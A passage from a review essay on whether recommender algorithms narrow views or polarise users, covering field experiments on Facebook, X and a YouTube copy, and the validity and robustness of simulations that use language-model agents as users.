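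Untrustworthy sources supplied about 2.6 per cent of the usual feed and 4.4 per cent of the chronological one. If the emergency measures had lowered the first figure by 24 per cent throughout the experiment, it would have been about 3.4 per cent without them. The chronological feed would still have contained more untrustworthy content, but the gap would have been little more than half as large. This rough correction is probably too large, because the drop began on 3 November, almost six weeks into the experiment. The two teams also used different measures. Guess and colleagues counted all posts from users whom Facebook had flagged repeatedly, while Bagchi and colleagues counted views of links to news sites with poor ratings for accuracy.

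Guess and colleagues had acknowledged that the results might change "if a different content ranking system were used" as the alternative to Facebook's algorithm. That does not fully answer the criticism, which concerns changes to Facebook's own algorithm. Random assignment still makes the experiment a fair comparison with the feed Facebook ran that autumn. The disagreement is over how far the result applies to the feed at other times.

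The criticism weakens the finding on attitudes less, because removing reshared posts cut untrustworthy content by 31 per cent without any significant effect on polarisation. A normal feed with more misinformation might still have polarised people more, which would have made a chronological feed look better by comparison. The criticism also applies less to the experiment by Nyhan and colleagues, because both groups had algorithmic feeds and the emergency measures presumably applied to both.

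Iyer quotes Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, who called the studies rigorous but said Meta "set the agenda in ways that affected the overall independence of the researchers".

### Twenty-three minutes on a copy of YouTube

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built their own video site for *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, so they didn't need a platform's cooperation. The site looked like YouTube and used real videos and recommendations. In four experiments with 8,883 people, they tested whether one-sided recommendations changed views on gun control or the minimum wage.

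In the first three experiments, people watched an opening video and then chose up to four more, each from a list of four. Liberals and conservatives started with a video from their own side, and moderates started with one from a randomly chosen side. Of the four recommendations in each list, three agreed with the video just watched under the "slanted" algorithm and two under the "balanced" one. The average session lasted 23 minutes. Afterwards, people answered questions that placed them on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative).

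The slanted algorithm changed what people watched. Compared with balanced recommendations, it raised the share of liberal videos that liberals chose by 6 percentage points and lowered the share that conservatives chose by 12 points. Most effects on opinion were too small to distinguish from zero. The exceptions came from one experiment on the minimum wage, in which slanted recommendations moved conservatives to the right by 0.03 on the opinion scale and moderates who began with a conservative video by 0.05. Liu and colleagues could reliably detect effects of 0.02 to 0.04, depending on the experiment.

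The slanted algorithm narrowed viewing only slightly because its recommendations followed the last video watched, so anyone who picked the one opposing video got a list that leaned the other way. A person choosing at random has a 75 per cent chance of picking a video from the original side at the first choice, then 62.5, 56 and 53 per cent. The average is about 62 per cent, compared with 50 per cent under the balanced algorithm, which is a difference of about half a video over four choices. The observed differences of 6 and 12 points amount to about a quarter and a half of a video. Differences this small could easily leave opinions unchanged even if one-sided viewing does persuade people.

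The fourth experiment, with about 1,000 people, used a stronger treatment. Participants could not choose what to watch, and saw a fixed sequence of videos that either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme. This increase had no detectable effect. Moderates' answers did differ depending on whether they saw liberal or conservative videos, so the questions were able to detect persuasion.

Twenty-three minutes is long for this kind of research. When Liu and colleagues reviewed a decade of similar experiments in the same journal, they found a median exposure of 101 seconds. But it is very short compared with years of daily viewing, and small effects might accumulate. Suppose each session moves someone by 0.002 on the scale, far too little for these experiments to detect. After 100 sessions the total is 0.2 if nothing fades. If a tenth of the accumulated shift fades before each new session,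 it levels off at

0.002 / 0.1 = 0.02,

which hardly matters. A single session cannot distinguish between these cases, and neither can a simulation whose author simply chooses how long opinions last.

The experiments also leave out some longer-term processes, since the site did not learn from each person's history and nobody could subscribe to a channel and receive its videos for months. Liu and colleagues add that they could have missed a small, susceptible group, that other topics might give different results, and that YouTube's earlier algorithms may have been more harmful.

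### Turning X's algorithm on and off

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on X that did find a change in political views. The researchers studied 4,965 active US users in the summer of 2023, without the company's involvement. X offered a chronological feed of posts from followed accounts and an algorithmic feed that reordered those posts and added others. Before the experiment, 76 per cent of participants used the algorithmic feed and the rest used the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of the two feeds and paid them to keep it for about seven weeks. About 85 per cent said they had mostly or always complied.

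This produced two experiments. Of the 1,206 people who had been using the chronological feed, some switched the algorithm on and the rest changed nothing. Of the 3,759 who had been using the algorithm, some switched it off.

| | Stayed chronological | Switched on | Stayed algorithmic | Switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritised issues important to Republicans | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
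| Thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Negative towards Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Switching on moved a combined index of policy views and opinions on current events by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, with a plausible range of 0.04 to 0.21. Affective polarisation and party allegiance did not change, with a combined estimate of −0.004. Views appeared to shift among Republicans and independents but hardly at all among Democrats, although the sample was too small to test this difference reliably.

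Switching off had an effect of 0.02 on the same index, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. That alone does not show that its effect differed in size from that of switching on, but the published figures allow a rough test. If switching off reversed the effect of switching on, the two effects would add up to zero. They add up to 0.14, with a margin of error of about 0.10, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

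Gauthier and colleagues propose that the algorithm introduces people to accounts they then choose to follow. People who switched it on became more likely to follow conservative political activists. These follows also affect the chronological feed, which shows posts from everyone a user follows. At the end of the experiment, the share of posts from conservative accounts in that feed would be 9 percentage points (60 per cent) higher for people who had switched the algorithm on than for people who had not.

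These figures imply that about 15 of every 100 posts came from conservative accounts in the chronological feeds of people who had never used the algorithm, and about 24 in the feeds of people who had. Someone in the second group who switches the algorithm off still follows the same accounts, so they still get about 24. To get down to 15, they would also have to unfollow the accounts they found through the algorithm. Switching the algorithm off therefore tests what happens when the ranking stops but its earlier effects remain.

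The evidence for this mechanism is weaker than the evidence for the shift in views. Gauthier and colleagues had lists of followed accounts for only 556 of the people who began on the chronological feed, so the difference between 8.0 and 11.7 per cent amounts to about ten people. They also never switched the algorithm on and then off again for the same participants. Instead, they inferred that its effects last by studying people who had already been using it, often perhaps for years.

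The asymmetry may have other explanations. People had to actively choose the chronological feed, and those who did were older and better educated and used X more for news. Adjusting for such differences did not remove the asymmetry, but these users may also have differed in ways the survey did not measure, such as how much control they wanted over their feed. People can also keep an opinion after they stop seeing the posts that persuaded them.

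If the accounts people follow preserve the algorithm's influence, that could explain why the chronological feed had no effect on attitudes in the Meta study. Most participants had presumably used Facebook's algorithm for years, and switching it off left their friends, pages and groups in place. This explains the result of Nyhan and colleagues less convincingly, because their treatment demoted the like-minded accounts themselves. However, they tested only a reduction in like-minded content, for ethical reasons, and they warn that an increase might raise polarisation by more than a reduction would lower it.

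A cleaner test would take people who had never used an algorithmic feed, turn the feed on for a random group, and later turn it off for a random half of that group. Resetting some participants' followed accounts when the feed is turned off would show whether those accounts sustain the effect.

### Influence without a filter bubble

The X experiment shows that a feed can influence opinion, but it doesn't show that a filter bubble did so. In Pariser's account, personalisation gives people more of what suits them, so that people with different views see increasingly different things. X's algorithm increased the conservative share of political posts for both political groups that Gauthier and colleagues examined:

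| Conservative share of political posts | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 5.4% | 9.3% |
| Republicans and independents | 52.4% | 54.2% |

The algorithm made the political mix in Democrats' feeds more varied. With political posts divided into conservative and all others, the entropy of their feeds rose from 0.21 to 0.31, while it stayed at about 0.69 for Republicans and independents. The gap between the two groups' feeds narrowed slightly, from 47 to 45 percentage points. An editor could have produced this pattern without any data on individuals by giving every reader a little more conservative material.

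Personalisation did play some part. For both groups, the algorithm promoted activists from a user's own side more strongly than those from the other side. It also cut posts from news organisations by more than half and showed more entertainment, which could have narrowed the feed in ways that a count of liberal and conservative posts would miss. The experiment does not separate these changes from the general increase in conservative content, so it cannot show which of them changed people's views.

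A feed could also become more one-sided without changing opinions. Someone who already holds a view may learn little from another post that agrees with it, while an unfamiliar argument can still persuade them. A simulation that links opinion only to the variety of a feed would miss this difference. It would also miss the direction of the content, which seems to have mattered more on X.

### Hostile posts and friendlier feeds

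Some later experiments changed the tone of political content as well as its slant. Piccardi and colleagues (2024), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, recruited 1,256 X users during the 2024 presidential campaign. For ten days, a language model identified posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility towards the other party, and software moved them up or down the users' feeds. Showing more or fewer of these posts changed feelings towards the other party by about two points on a 100-point thermometer, with no detectable difference between the parties.

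Both raising and lowering exposure had an effect in this experiment, so the asymmetry on X does not apply to every change in a feed. One likely reason is that the software acted directly on the posts people saw, wherever they came from, while a chronological feed can still be full of hostile posts from accounts the user follows.

A researcher quoted by Science Media Centre Spain suggests that this helps explain the mixed evidence, in which adjusting the ideological mix of a feed often has little effect but reducing animosity has a measurable one. The same researcher warns that the experiment measured only short-term effects and took place at the most heated stage of a campaign, among people whose feeds were already full of politics.

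*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) addressed the question of duration with a larger experiment, which ran from September 2024 to February 2025. It tested five alternative rankings on 9,386 people who used Facebook, Reddit and X on a computer. A browser extension changed each feed before the user saw it. Two rankings promoted posts with qualities such as curiosity and compassion, and one of these also demoted insults and outrage. A third added news from 95 credible outlets of varied politics. The fourth replaced political posts with ones likely to interest both parties, and the fifth replaced them with ones that challenged stereotypes about the parties.

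Affective polarisation fell by an average of 0.027 standard deviations across all five rankings. The gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other fell by about 1.5 points. Stray, Baker and colleagues compare this with an average increase of 0.6 points a year over recent decades, so the drop equals about two and a half years of that increase. They found no effect on news knowledge, well-being, empathy for the other side or support for partisan violence.

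The evidence for this small effect is not very strong. The researchers had planned to test ten outcomes, so there was a fair chance that at least one would reach statistical significance by luck. The final survey also received only 3,739 responses, although the people who dropped out did not differ significantly from those who stayed. However, the extension could not alter feeds on phones, so a platform that made the same changes on every device might have a larger effect.

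Taken individually, only two of the rankings significantly reduced polarisation. One demoted toxic posts, which supports the idea that hostility matters. The other added varied news, so a broader feed may also help. The two that replaced political posts with material meant to cross party lines had no significant effect. But with about 1,400 people assigned to each ranking, the differences between them could be due to chance.

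Seeing more opposing views can also increase polarisation. *Radicalization Kinetics under Algorithmic Exposure in a Stochastic Multiplex Model* (2026), which simulates people who can move away from opinions they dislike, cites a field experiment by Bail and colleagues that found this effect. It also cites a field experiment in which opposing views reduced hostility, and acknowledges that controlled experiments have found little evidence of people moving away from opposing opinions. Modellers can therefore find some experimental support for assuming that opposing views attract people, repel them or have no effect, depending on which study they use.

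Experiments on scattered individuals may also miss effects that depend on many people changing at once. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) tested a model of such effects with hundreds of human participants, whose activity continually updated the rankings. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulated a switch to chronological feeds and reported that the debate as a whole became less segregated. Gauthier and colleagues had found no change in individuals' affective polarisation, but the two results are compatible because groups can mix more without liking each other better. A platform could look for both kinds of change by randomly assigning whole communities to a new ranking, so that people's friends would have the new feed too.

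## Do simulated users behave like real ones?

Researchers who build a rule-based simulation have to choose how users react to opposing views, and the experiments support several answers. Language-model agents appear to remove this choice because the model generates the reactions, but that is an improvement only if the agents react as people do.

### Four levels of accuracy

Researchers can compare a simulated population with a real one at four levels.

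| Level | What a researcher compares | Example of success |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible individuals | An agent's words and actions with a judge's idea of a person | Annotators find an agent's chat about films believable |
| Individual choices | An agent's choices with those of the person it represents | The agent picks the film that the person went on to watch |
| Group patterns | Totals and distributions across both populations | The ten most popular films get the same share of views |
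| Responses to a change | The difference that a change makes to agents and to people | Hiding view counts reduces the viewing of hits by the same amount |

An agent that succeeds at one level may still fail at the next. It can chat convincingly about its love of westerns yet choose different films than the person it represents does. A rating of the chat alone, like the believability scores in the RecAgent study, would miss this difference.

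Simulated users can predict individual choices accurately and still get the group pattern wrong. Suppose everyone has a 60 per cent chance of watching the current hit. An agent that always watches it will match a real person's choice 60 per cent of the time, and no other rule does better with this information. But a population of these agents gives the hit 100 per cent of the views instead of 60, so a study that used them would overstate concentration.

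A simulation can match the overall pattern of users' choices and still mispredict how they would respond to a change. Suppose a page lists football above cooking, and 60 of every 100 people choose football. A modeller could reproduce this equally well with 60 agents who always choose football and 40 who always choose cooking, or with 100 agents who each have a 60 per cent chance of choosing whatever is listed first. If the platform moves cooking to the top, football keeps 60 per cent of the choices in the first model but falls to 40 per cent in the second.

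A simulation can also match one group pattern and miss another. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used *OASIS*, a social media simulator with up to a million agents, to recreate the spread of 198 real Twitter posts. On average, the simulated posts reached about as many people as the real ones, but through shorter chains of reposts. The error for a single post was typically around 30 per cent. The researchers note that averages can look more accurate because overestimates for some posts offset underestimates for others.

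### What 35 simulations checked

Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, reviewed how researchers validate simulations that use language-model agents. They searched the Scopus database in March 2025, found 209 papers, and added others from reference lists. They kept 35 that set out to simulate human social behaviour with several agents whose actions affected one another. These include RecAgent and OASIS. The criteria exclude simulators whose agents never interact, such as Agent4Rec.

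The review sorts validation methods into subjective ones, which depend on someone's impression, and objective ones, which depend on measurement. Some papers used several methods, so the counts add up to more than 35.

| Method | Type | Papers using it as a main method | Papers using it as support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement by people or language models | Subjective | 12 | 2 |
| Match to well-known social patterns | Subjective | 14 | 6 |
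| Comparison with other models | Subjective | 1 | 3 |
| Comparison with data from people | Objective | 12 | 4 |
| Internal consistency | Objective | 1 | 3 |
| Comparison with other models | Objective | 1 | 2 |

Fifteen of the 35 papers relied entirely on subjective methods, and 22 used them as their primary evidence. Some used a language model to judge whether a language model's output was realistic, which is circular. Human judges are not much more reliable, because untrained people are poor at telling generated text from human text.

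Objective checks can also measure the wrong thing. Many simulations of social media aim to show how an algorithm affects users, but researchers check whether the agents' posts resemble real posts in style. Larooij and Törnberg argue that it would be better to check how agents share posts, form connections and react to what they see. They apply a standard called operational validity, which requires a model's output to be accurate enough for its intended purpose.

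RecAgent shows that a simulator can pass several tests without support for its main claim. An earlier version of the review, *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), credits it with four kinds of validation, more than most of the other papers. However, the comparison with real people covered only which films they picked over a short period. The evidence for the information cocoon is that the simulation produced a known pattern, and it doesn't include a measurement of how much real viewers' choices narrow under the same conditions.

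One person did all the coding for the review, and the search ended in March 2025. A later audit, *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025, revised September 2026), covers 576 simulations from 350 papers. One of its criteria is whether researchers used data from real societies as their reference when they compared agents with people. Among studies with enough information to judge, 36 per cent did. The figure was 58 per cent for studies of polarisation, echo chambers and information cocoons, and 18 per cent for studies of conformity.

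### Why language models make validation harder

Simulations were difficult to validate before language models existed, and Larooij and Törnberg think language models make the problem worse. One reason is that a language model has no simple rule that researchers can inspect, and the same text can produce different choices in different runs. They conclude that these simulations are too complicated to serve as simple thought experiments and too poorly matched to reality to serve as forecasts. In the published version of their review, they are more hopeful than in the earlier version about a third use, trying out ideas at an early stage of research.

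Another reason is that language models often exaggerate the differences between social groups when they imitate members of those groups. Suppose a population is half women and half men, and 60 per cent of the women and 40 per cent of the men choose dramas. If the simulated figures are 90 and 10 per cent, dramas still get half of all choices, so checking the total would not reveal the error. But the gap between the groups has grown from 20 percentage points to 80. A recommender trained on these choices would start with two divided audiences, and a researcher might blame the recommender for a division that came from the language model.

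Agents may also produce the result a researcher expects because it was in their training data. Language models are trained on scientific papers and textbooks as well as everyday writing, so they may reproduce published findings. Larooij and Törnberg call this data leakage, and it is especially troublesome when the only check on a simulation is whether it matches well-known social patterns. If the training data included articles about filter bubbles, a simulated bubble may partly reproduce what those articles describe.

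To find out how often this could happen, *The PIMMUR Principles* gave six recent language models the instructions from the simulations it had collected and asked what each study was about. The models identified the aim in 65 per cent of cases overall. The rate was about 63 per cent for studies of polarisation, echo chambers and cocoons, and 84 per cent for studies of conformity. In a pilot with older models, the overall rate was 51 per cent. The paper takes the rise as a sign that the problem grows as models improve, but the pilot covered only 39 papers, so the two figures come from different samples.

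The audit also tested whether agents that recognise an experiment act on that knowledge. It repeated a simulation of balance theory, which predicts, for example, that two friends will share the same enemies. In the original version, researchers told agents about everyone's relationships, and 61 per cent of the groups of three ended in a balanced state. The share fell to 34 per cent when agents had to work out the relationships from conversation. Agents in the original version often mentioned the theory in their reasoning, so they probably drew on it. However, the new version also gave agents less information about who was friends with whom, which could account for part of the fall.

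Sometimes researchers write the expected result directly into the agents' instructions. In a simulation of false news, researchers told agents to favour information that fitted their beliefs, as people often do. When that line was removed, the share of agents that believed the false news fell from 56 to 33 per cent. RecLoop's instruction to stay consistent with past choices raises the same problem.

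### Conformity as a test case

Conformity is a good test of language-model agents because they can be compared with human experiments. Yang, Zhang and colleagues based one simulation on an experiment in which Muchnik and colleagues added random votes to comments on a news site. The simulation used 116,932 real Reddit comments on seven topics and 3,600 agents created with a small language model, Llama 3 8B. Some comments started with an artificial like, some with an artificial dislike and the rest with neither. The simulation ran for 40 steps and ranked posts with Reddit's published formula, which favours recent and popular posts.

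Comments given an initial like ended with similar average scores among agents and people, but those given an initial dislike ended with significantly lower scores among agents. Agents tended to add further dislikes or fewer likes to the disliked comments, while people tended to correct the score. The paper shows these results in charts without listing the averages. It concludes that agents are more prone to herding and that humans "possess a stronger critical mind". The results support the narrower conclusion that agents differed from people only in their response to an initial dislike.

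Even this difference may not be due to conformity. At each step, an automated account published 200 posts, each with up to ten comments, and about 360 agents became active and read one post each, so posts were read fewer than two times on average. A comment that began with a dislike therefore had little chance to recover, however independent the agents were.

The choice of human benchmark matters too. Users of the news site corrected artificial dislikes, but Reddit users in Glenski and Weninger's experiment did not. OASIS imitates Reddit, so its agents might have looked much more human if the researchers had compared them with Reddit users.

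In another experiment, agents discussed false statements such as "Shanghai is a twin city of Atlanta". With 100 agents, an initial vote had no visible effect on how strongly their comments disagreed with the statement. With 10,000 agents, posts that began with a dislike drew clearly more disagreement. Yang, Zhang and colleagues conclude that herding grows with population size. But the larger run also had about a hundred times as many posts, which makes a small difference easier to detect.

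In their copy of the music market, Hashemi and colleagues found that agents usually herded more than people. To see whether the market corrected its early mistakes, they also split the sequence of choices in each world in two and compared the popularity of songs in each half with their popularity in the independent group. Among people, the later choices agreed better with the independent ones than the earlier choices did in 15 of the 16 worlds. With songs in random order, the average correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.77, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Among agents, the correlation rose in some worlds and fell in others, and the average change was close to zero when the most popular songs were listed first. An accidental hit could therefore last longer in a simulation with such agents than it would among people.

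Agents also responded differently from people to the order of the list. Sorting songs by popularity increased the agents' average divergence from independent choices by about two-thirds. That average was nine times the human figure without sorting but only four times with it, so sorting must have multiplied the human figure by three or four. One likely reason is that people pay most attention to the top of a list, while most of the models chose almost evenly from all 48 positions when they saw no counts. A recommender influences users largely through what it puts first, so agents that read the whole list evenly could misrepresent that influence even if they herded as much as people do overall.

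The more capable models, which herded less, also produced hits closer to people's in predictability. When songs were sorted, hits from GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were slightly more predictable than people's. But when songs were in random order, all 13 models produced less predictable hits than people did. Hashemi and colleagues add that lower susceptibility to herding did not ensure that a model's market corrected itself.

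Newer models still conform, as Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, found with six models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. They asked each model to fill a gap in ten sentences, repeating each question 100 times. They then offered a choice of words, first with no other answers and later with a report that up to ten other participants had all picked the word the model chose less often. Their measure is

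Δₙ = sₙ − s₀,

where s₀ is how often the model chooses that word alone and sₙ is how often it does so after hearing from *n* others. If a model picks the word in 10 of 100 trials alone and in 59 after hearing from ten others, the shift is 49 percentage points. The table gives the average shift away from a model's favourite word when ten others chose an alternative.

| The word that the others chose | Average shift |
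|---|---|
| One that the model often gave unprompted | 49 points |
| One it never gave, with nearly the same meaning | 30 points |
| One it never gave, with partly the same meaning | 24 points |
| One it never gave, with a different meaning | 0 points |

Five others had about as much effect as ten, which resembles Asch's finding that three people had almost as much effect as fifteen. But Asch's subjects often accepted answers that were plainly wrong, while the models almost never did. The results can't be compared directly, because the study had no human participants and its task allowed several acceptable words in a sentence, whereas only one of Asch's lines was the right length. For words the models had often chosen themselves, the shift with ten others ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash, so the level of conformity in a simulation could depend heavily on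 which model it uses.

Models probably also conform for different reasons than people do. Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, point out that language models do not feel approval or embarrassment as people do. When a model conforms, it must be following learned habits or instructions, or treating other answers as evidence. Models may therefore be adequate for simulating informational influence, such as the effect of a view count, but they are riskier for simulating normative influence, such as the effect of public likes among friends. *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) cites an earlier study in which models obeyed authority figures more than groups of peers, which differs from the human pattern.

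How much agents follow the herd also depends on how they learn what others chose. Cho, Guntuku and Ungar (2025), in *Herd Behavior*, told agents how many others had chosen each answer. Agents changed their answers most when they were unsure and saw the others as confident. With the most persuasive presentation, they changed 63 per cent of the time. *The PIMMUR Principles* repeated the experiment as a round-table discussion, in which agents had to infer what the others thought. Herding shrank, and in some versions disappeared.

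They conclude that the original effect was probably an artefact of a design that the models could easily recognise. But a stated count is also a clearer signal than a conversation, so people might follow it more too. Real platforms display counts of views and likes, so the original design is more realistic for studying recommenders, even if it is less realistic for studying conversation.

### Simulated and real users of a recommender

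Researchers rarely compare simulated users directly with real people in interactive settings, according to *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025). One of the closest comparisons for recommenders comes from ConvApparel, a Google dataset of 4,146 conversations in which people shopped for clothes with an AI system. Some people had a good recommender and others a deliberately bad one, and they reported how satisfied or frustrated they felt. Researchers can therefore test whether simulated shoppers react to poor recommendations as people do. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) reports that a gap between simulated and real shoppers remained even when the simulated ones were told to "quit if overly annoyed".

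The same paper criticizes most simulators for setting in advance how willing a customer is to buy, so the customer cannot choose to buy nothing. Rule-based simulators that make every user choose an item have the same fault.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found similar excess cooperation in a larger comparison of 31 simulators with 451 people, who worked through 165 tasks with an AI assistant rather than a recommender. The simulated users were also too alike, showed little realistic frustration, and gave more positive feedback than people did. If simulated viewers have the same tendencies, they will complain too little about a repetitive feed, and the recommender may not be the cause of their similarity to one another.

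Some errors come from how researchers describe an agent. *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences* (2026) examines simulators in which a trait meant to control an agent's behaviour also alters what it seems to like. This could affect the study by Feng and colleagues, who set their agents' activity to the maximum when instructing them to explore. If higher activity also makes agents less selective, some of the extra variety in their feeds did not come from exploring.

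Newer evaluations look more closely at the mix of behaviours across users and at how users react. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) sorts behaviour into clusters and compares how common each cluster is among real and simulated users. This can reveal when simulated users are individually plausible but nearly identical. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) also compares how real and simulated users' feedback changes after an AI assistant makes an error. A recommender study could similarly show agents a run of unwanted videos and check whether they skip, complain and leave as often as people do.

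### How accurate do the agents need to be?

Defenders of these simulations can reply that no model reproduces everything, so a model needs to be accurate only for its purpose. Larooij and Törnberg accept this principle. A researcher comparing two recommenders needs agents that prefer the better one, even if they watch more or fewer films than people do. Agent4Rec provides some evidence that agents can do this, since its agents watched a larger share of the films from a good recommender than of randomly chosen ones.

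This defence is weaker for studies of narrowing, because errors can build up through the feedback loop. Suppose people accept 50 per cent of the items on a good list and 20 per cent of those on a poor one, while agents accept 55 per cent and 50 per cent. The agents still rank the lists correctly, but they accept two and a half times as many items from the poor list as people would, and the recommender learns from all of them. After several rounds, the simulated feed could move in a direction that real users would have stopped.

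Another reply is that agents improve when researchers fit them to data from real individuals. Almost all the simulations in the review by Larooij and Törnberg used a general language model and described each person in a prompt, so the review provides little evidence about agents trained on people's behaviour. In *OASIS*, replacing users' real hourly activity with constant activity made the simulated spread of posts less accurate. SimUSER's agents gave ratings closer to real users' when they could look up their own past ratings. Other researchers now train the language model itself on records of real users.

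Those records cover only people's choices among the items an earlier recommender showed them, so better training on them cannot reveal how people would have reacted to other items. An agent could learn to copy a football fan's clicks perfectly and still not predict whether that fan would watch cooking videos, if the recommender never showed any. Researchers could collect the missing data by showing real users some randomly chosen items, and could hold back part of it to test the agents.

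## Do the results survive a change of measure or design?

Even a simulation with lifelike users involves choices that researchers cannot settle with data about people, such as how to calculate the similarity between two users, or whether to write an agent's profile as a paragraph or a list. A conclusion is robust if it holds when researchers make other reasonable choices. A group at Princeton tested this with rule-based users, and a group at the University of Southern California tested it with language-model agents. Both found seemingly trivial details that changed the outcome.

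### Four simulations, four measures

Winecoff and colleagues compared four simulations that seem to contradict each other. Chaney and colleagues and Mansoury and colleagues attribute narrowing to the recommender's feedback loop, while Jiang and colleagues and Aridor and colleagues attribute it to the users. Winecoff and colleagues argue that the simulations differ in their items, their recommenders and what they measured, so nobody can conclude that the results differ because only the second pair gave users a bias, such as a dislike of risk or an interest that grows with every click.

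| Simulation | Main measure | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Chaney and colleagues | Overlap between sets of consumed items | Two users at the same time |
| Aridor and colleagues | Distance between consecutive items on the ring | One user's choice and the next |
| Jiang and colleagues | Distance of interests from their starting point | One user now and at the start |
| Mansoury and colleagues | Divergence between preferences, by genre | One user now and at the start; men and women |

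One of these measures can change while another stays the same. For example, if a user's profile goes from 60 per cent football and 40 per cent cooking to the reverse, its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original is 0.08, but it is as varied as before.

The simulations can be compared directly on only one measure, Jaccard similarity, and there they show some agreement. Recommendation raised it in Aridor and colleagues' simulation, as it had in Chaney and colleagues'. Winecoff and colleagues suggest that most simulations should report a few core measures alongside any new ones, as researchers who study recommender accuracy already do.

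### One line of code

The Princeton group rebuilt the simulation by Chaney and colleagues and found that the choice of measure can matter even within one simulation. The original study paired each user with the most similar other user and compared the pair's overlap with the overlap the same pair would have under the ideal recommender.

The group at first assumed that "most similar" meant similar in true taste. True tastes never change in this simulation, so the pairs would stay the same throughout and across algorithms. Chaney and colleagues had instead used each algorithm's own representation of its users, a difference of one line of code among hundreds. That representation changes every time the algorithm retrains.

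Winecoff and colleagues ran both versions 400 times. When they paired users by how the algorithm represented them, the recommenders made users more alike than the ideal recommender did. But matrix factorisation and content filtering made users less alike than the ideal recommender did when the pairs were based on true taste.

For example, suppose songs 1 to 4 are jazz and songs 5 to 8 are folk. The algorithm has little data and wrongly treats Ann as similar to Cara, and Ben as similar to Dan.

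| User | True taste | Songs under the ideal recommender | Songs under the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Jazz | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 5 |
| Ben | Jazz | 1, 2, 4 | 3, 4, 8 |
| Cara | Folk | 5, 6, 7 | 1, 5, 6 |
| Dan | Folk | 5, 6, 8 | 3, 7, 8 |

The same eight playlists support three different conclusions:

| Pairs | Similarity under the ideal recommender | Similarity under the algorithm | Change |
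|---|---|---|---|
| The algorithm's pairs: Ann and Cara, Ben and Dan | 0 | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| Pairs by true taste: Ann and Ben, Cara and Dan | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| All six possible pairs | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0 |

The first two rules both bias the result. The algorithm's pairs are the people it is most likely to give similar lists, so pairing them tends to produce high similarity scores. Pairing by true taste tends to understate similarity, because when an algorithm mistakenly gives two jazz lovers different songs, the error counts as diversity. This probably explains why a random recommender produced far less similarity than the ideal one on this measure.

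Using each algorithm to pair users with their most similar user also makes algorithms harder to compare. A popularity ranking represents every user in the same way, so its pairs are arbitrary. Matrix factorisation distinguishes between users, so its pairs are close neighbours. Similarity scores for these two systems therefore describe different kinds of relationship.

Researchers can pair users by true taste to test whether like-minded people become more alike than they should, and use random pairs or all pairs to test whether a whole population becomes too uniform. The evidence for the population claim is more consistent, because Chaney and colleagues found excess similarity between random pairs and Aridor and colleagues found it across all pairs. The reversal therefore weakens the claim about near neighbours more than the claim about the population.

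### A shared simulator

Rebuilding the simulation took months, although the original report was unusually detailed. *T-RECS* (Lucherini, Sun and colleagues, 2021), by the same group, describes meetings about the meaning of single phrases. The group could not tell, for example, whether a new item shown to a user once might appear again later. They did not ask for the original code, and they tried many versions before settling on the one whose results came closest to the published ones. That makes their replication weaker evidence than a match at the first attempt, because choosing the closest version favours agreement. The replication did reproduce the finding that repeated training makes users much more alike than a single round of training does.

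T-RECS, which came out of this work, is a free software package for building such simulations. Researchers can replace the users, the items, the recommender or the measures and keep the rest. If two simulations disagree, someone could in principle put the simulated users from one into the other and see whether it then gives the first one's result. This was hard to do before because 12 of the 15 earlier simulations that Lucherini and colleagues surveyed ran on software written for one study. Lucherini and colleagues also found very little consistency in the measures those simulations used.

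The group used T-RECS to simulate creators who adapt to their audience, which most earlier simulations had left out. Each creator starts with a broad range of items and then shifts towards whatever users chose. The variety of each creator's output fell under every recommender, including the random and ideal ones, and it fell furthest under popularity ranking and social filtering. The drop under random recommendation suggests that supply can narrow without personalisation. But Lucherini and colleagues programmed creators to move towards their recent successes, so some narrowing was to be expected. They present the result as a first exploration.

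Jaccard similarity was unsuitable for this version. Suppose one person watches only creator C and another only creator D. If the creators gradually start making similar videos, their viewers' habits become more alike, but the viewers still have no video in common, so their Jaccard similarity stays at 0.

Lucherini and colleagues therefore measured the distance between the average items that two users consume. They report that this distance rose above the ideal level under all the other recommenders, and conclude that users became more alike. But by their definition, a larger distance means that users are less alike, so the rise seems to support the opposite conclusion.

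A shared tool removes accidental differences in code, but researchers still have to choose a measure. T-RECS deliberately includes only a few measures, and two teams using it could pair users differently. In their blog post *Studying the societal impact of recommender systems using simulation*, Lucherini, Sun and colleagues nevertheless defend simulation as one necessary method among several. They argue that studies of real platforms usually capture one moment, whereas users and algorithms change each other over years.

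### Rising and falling in the same simulation

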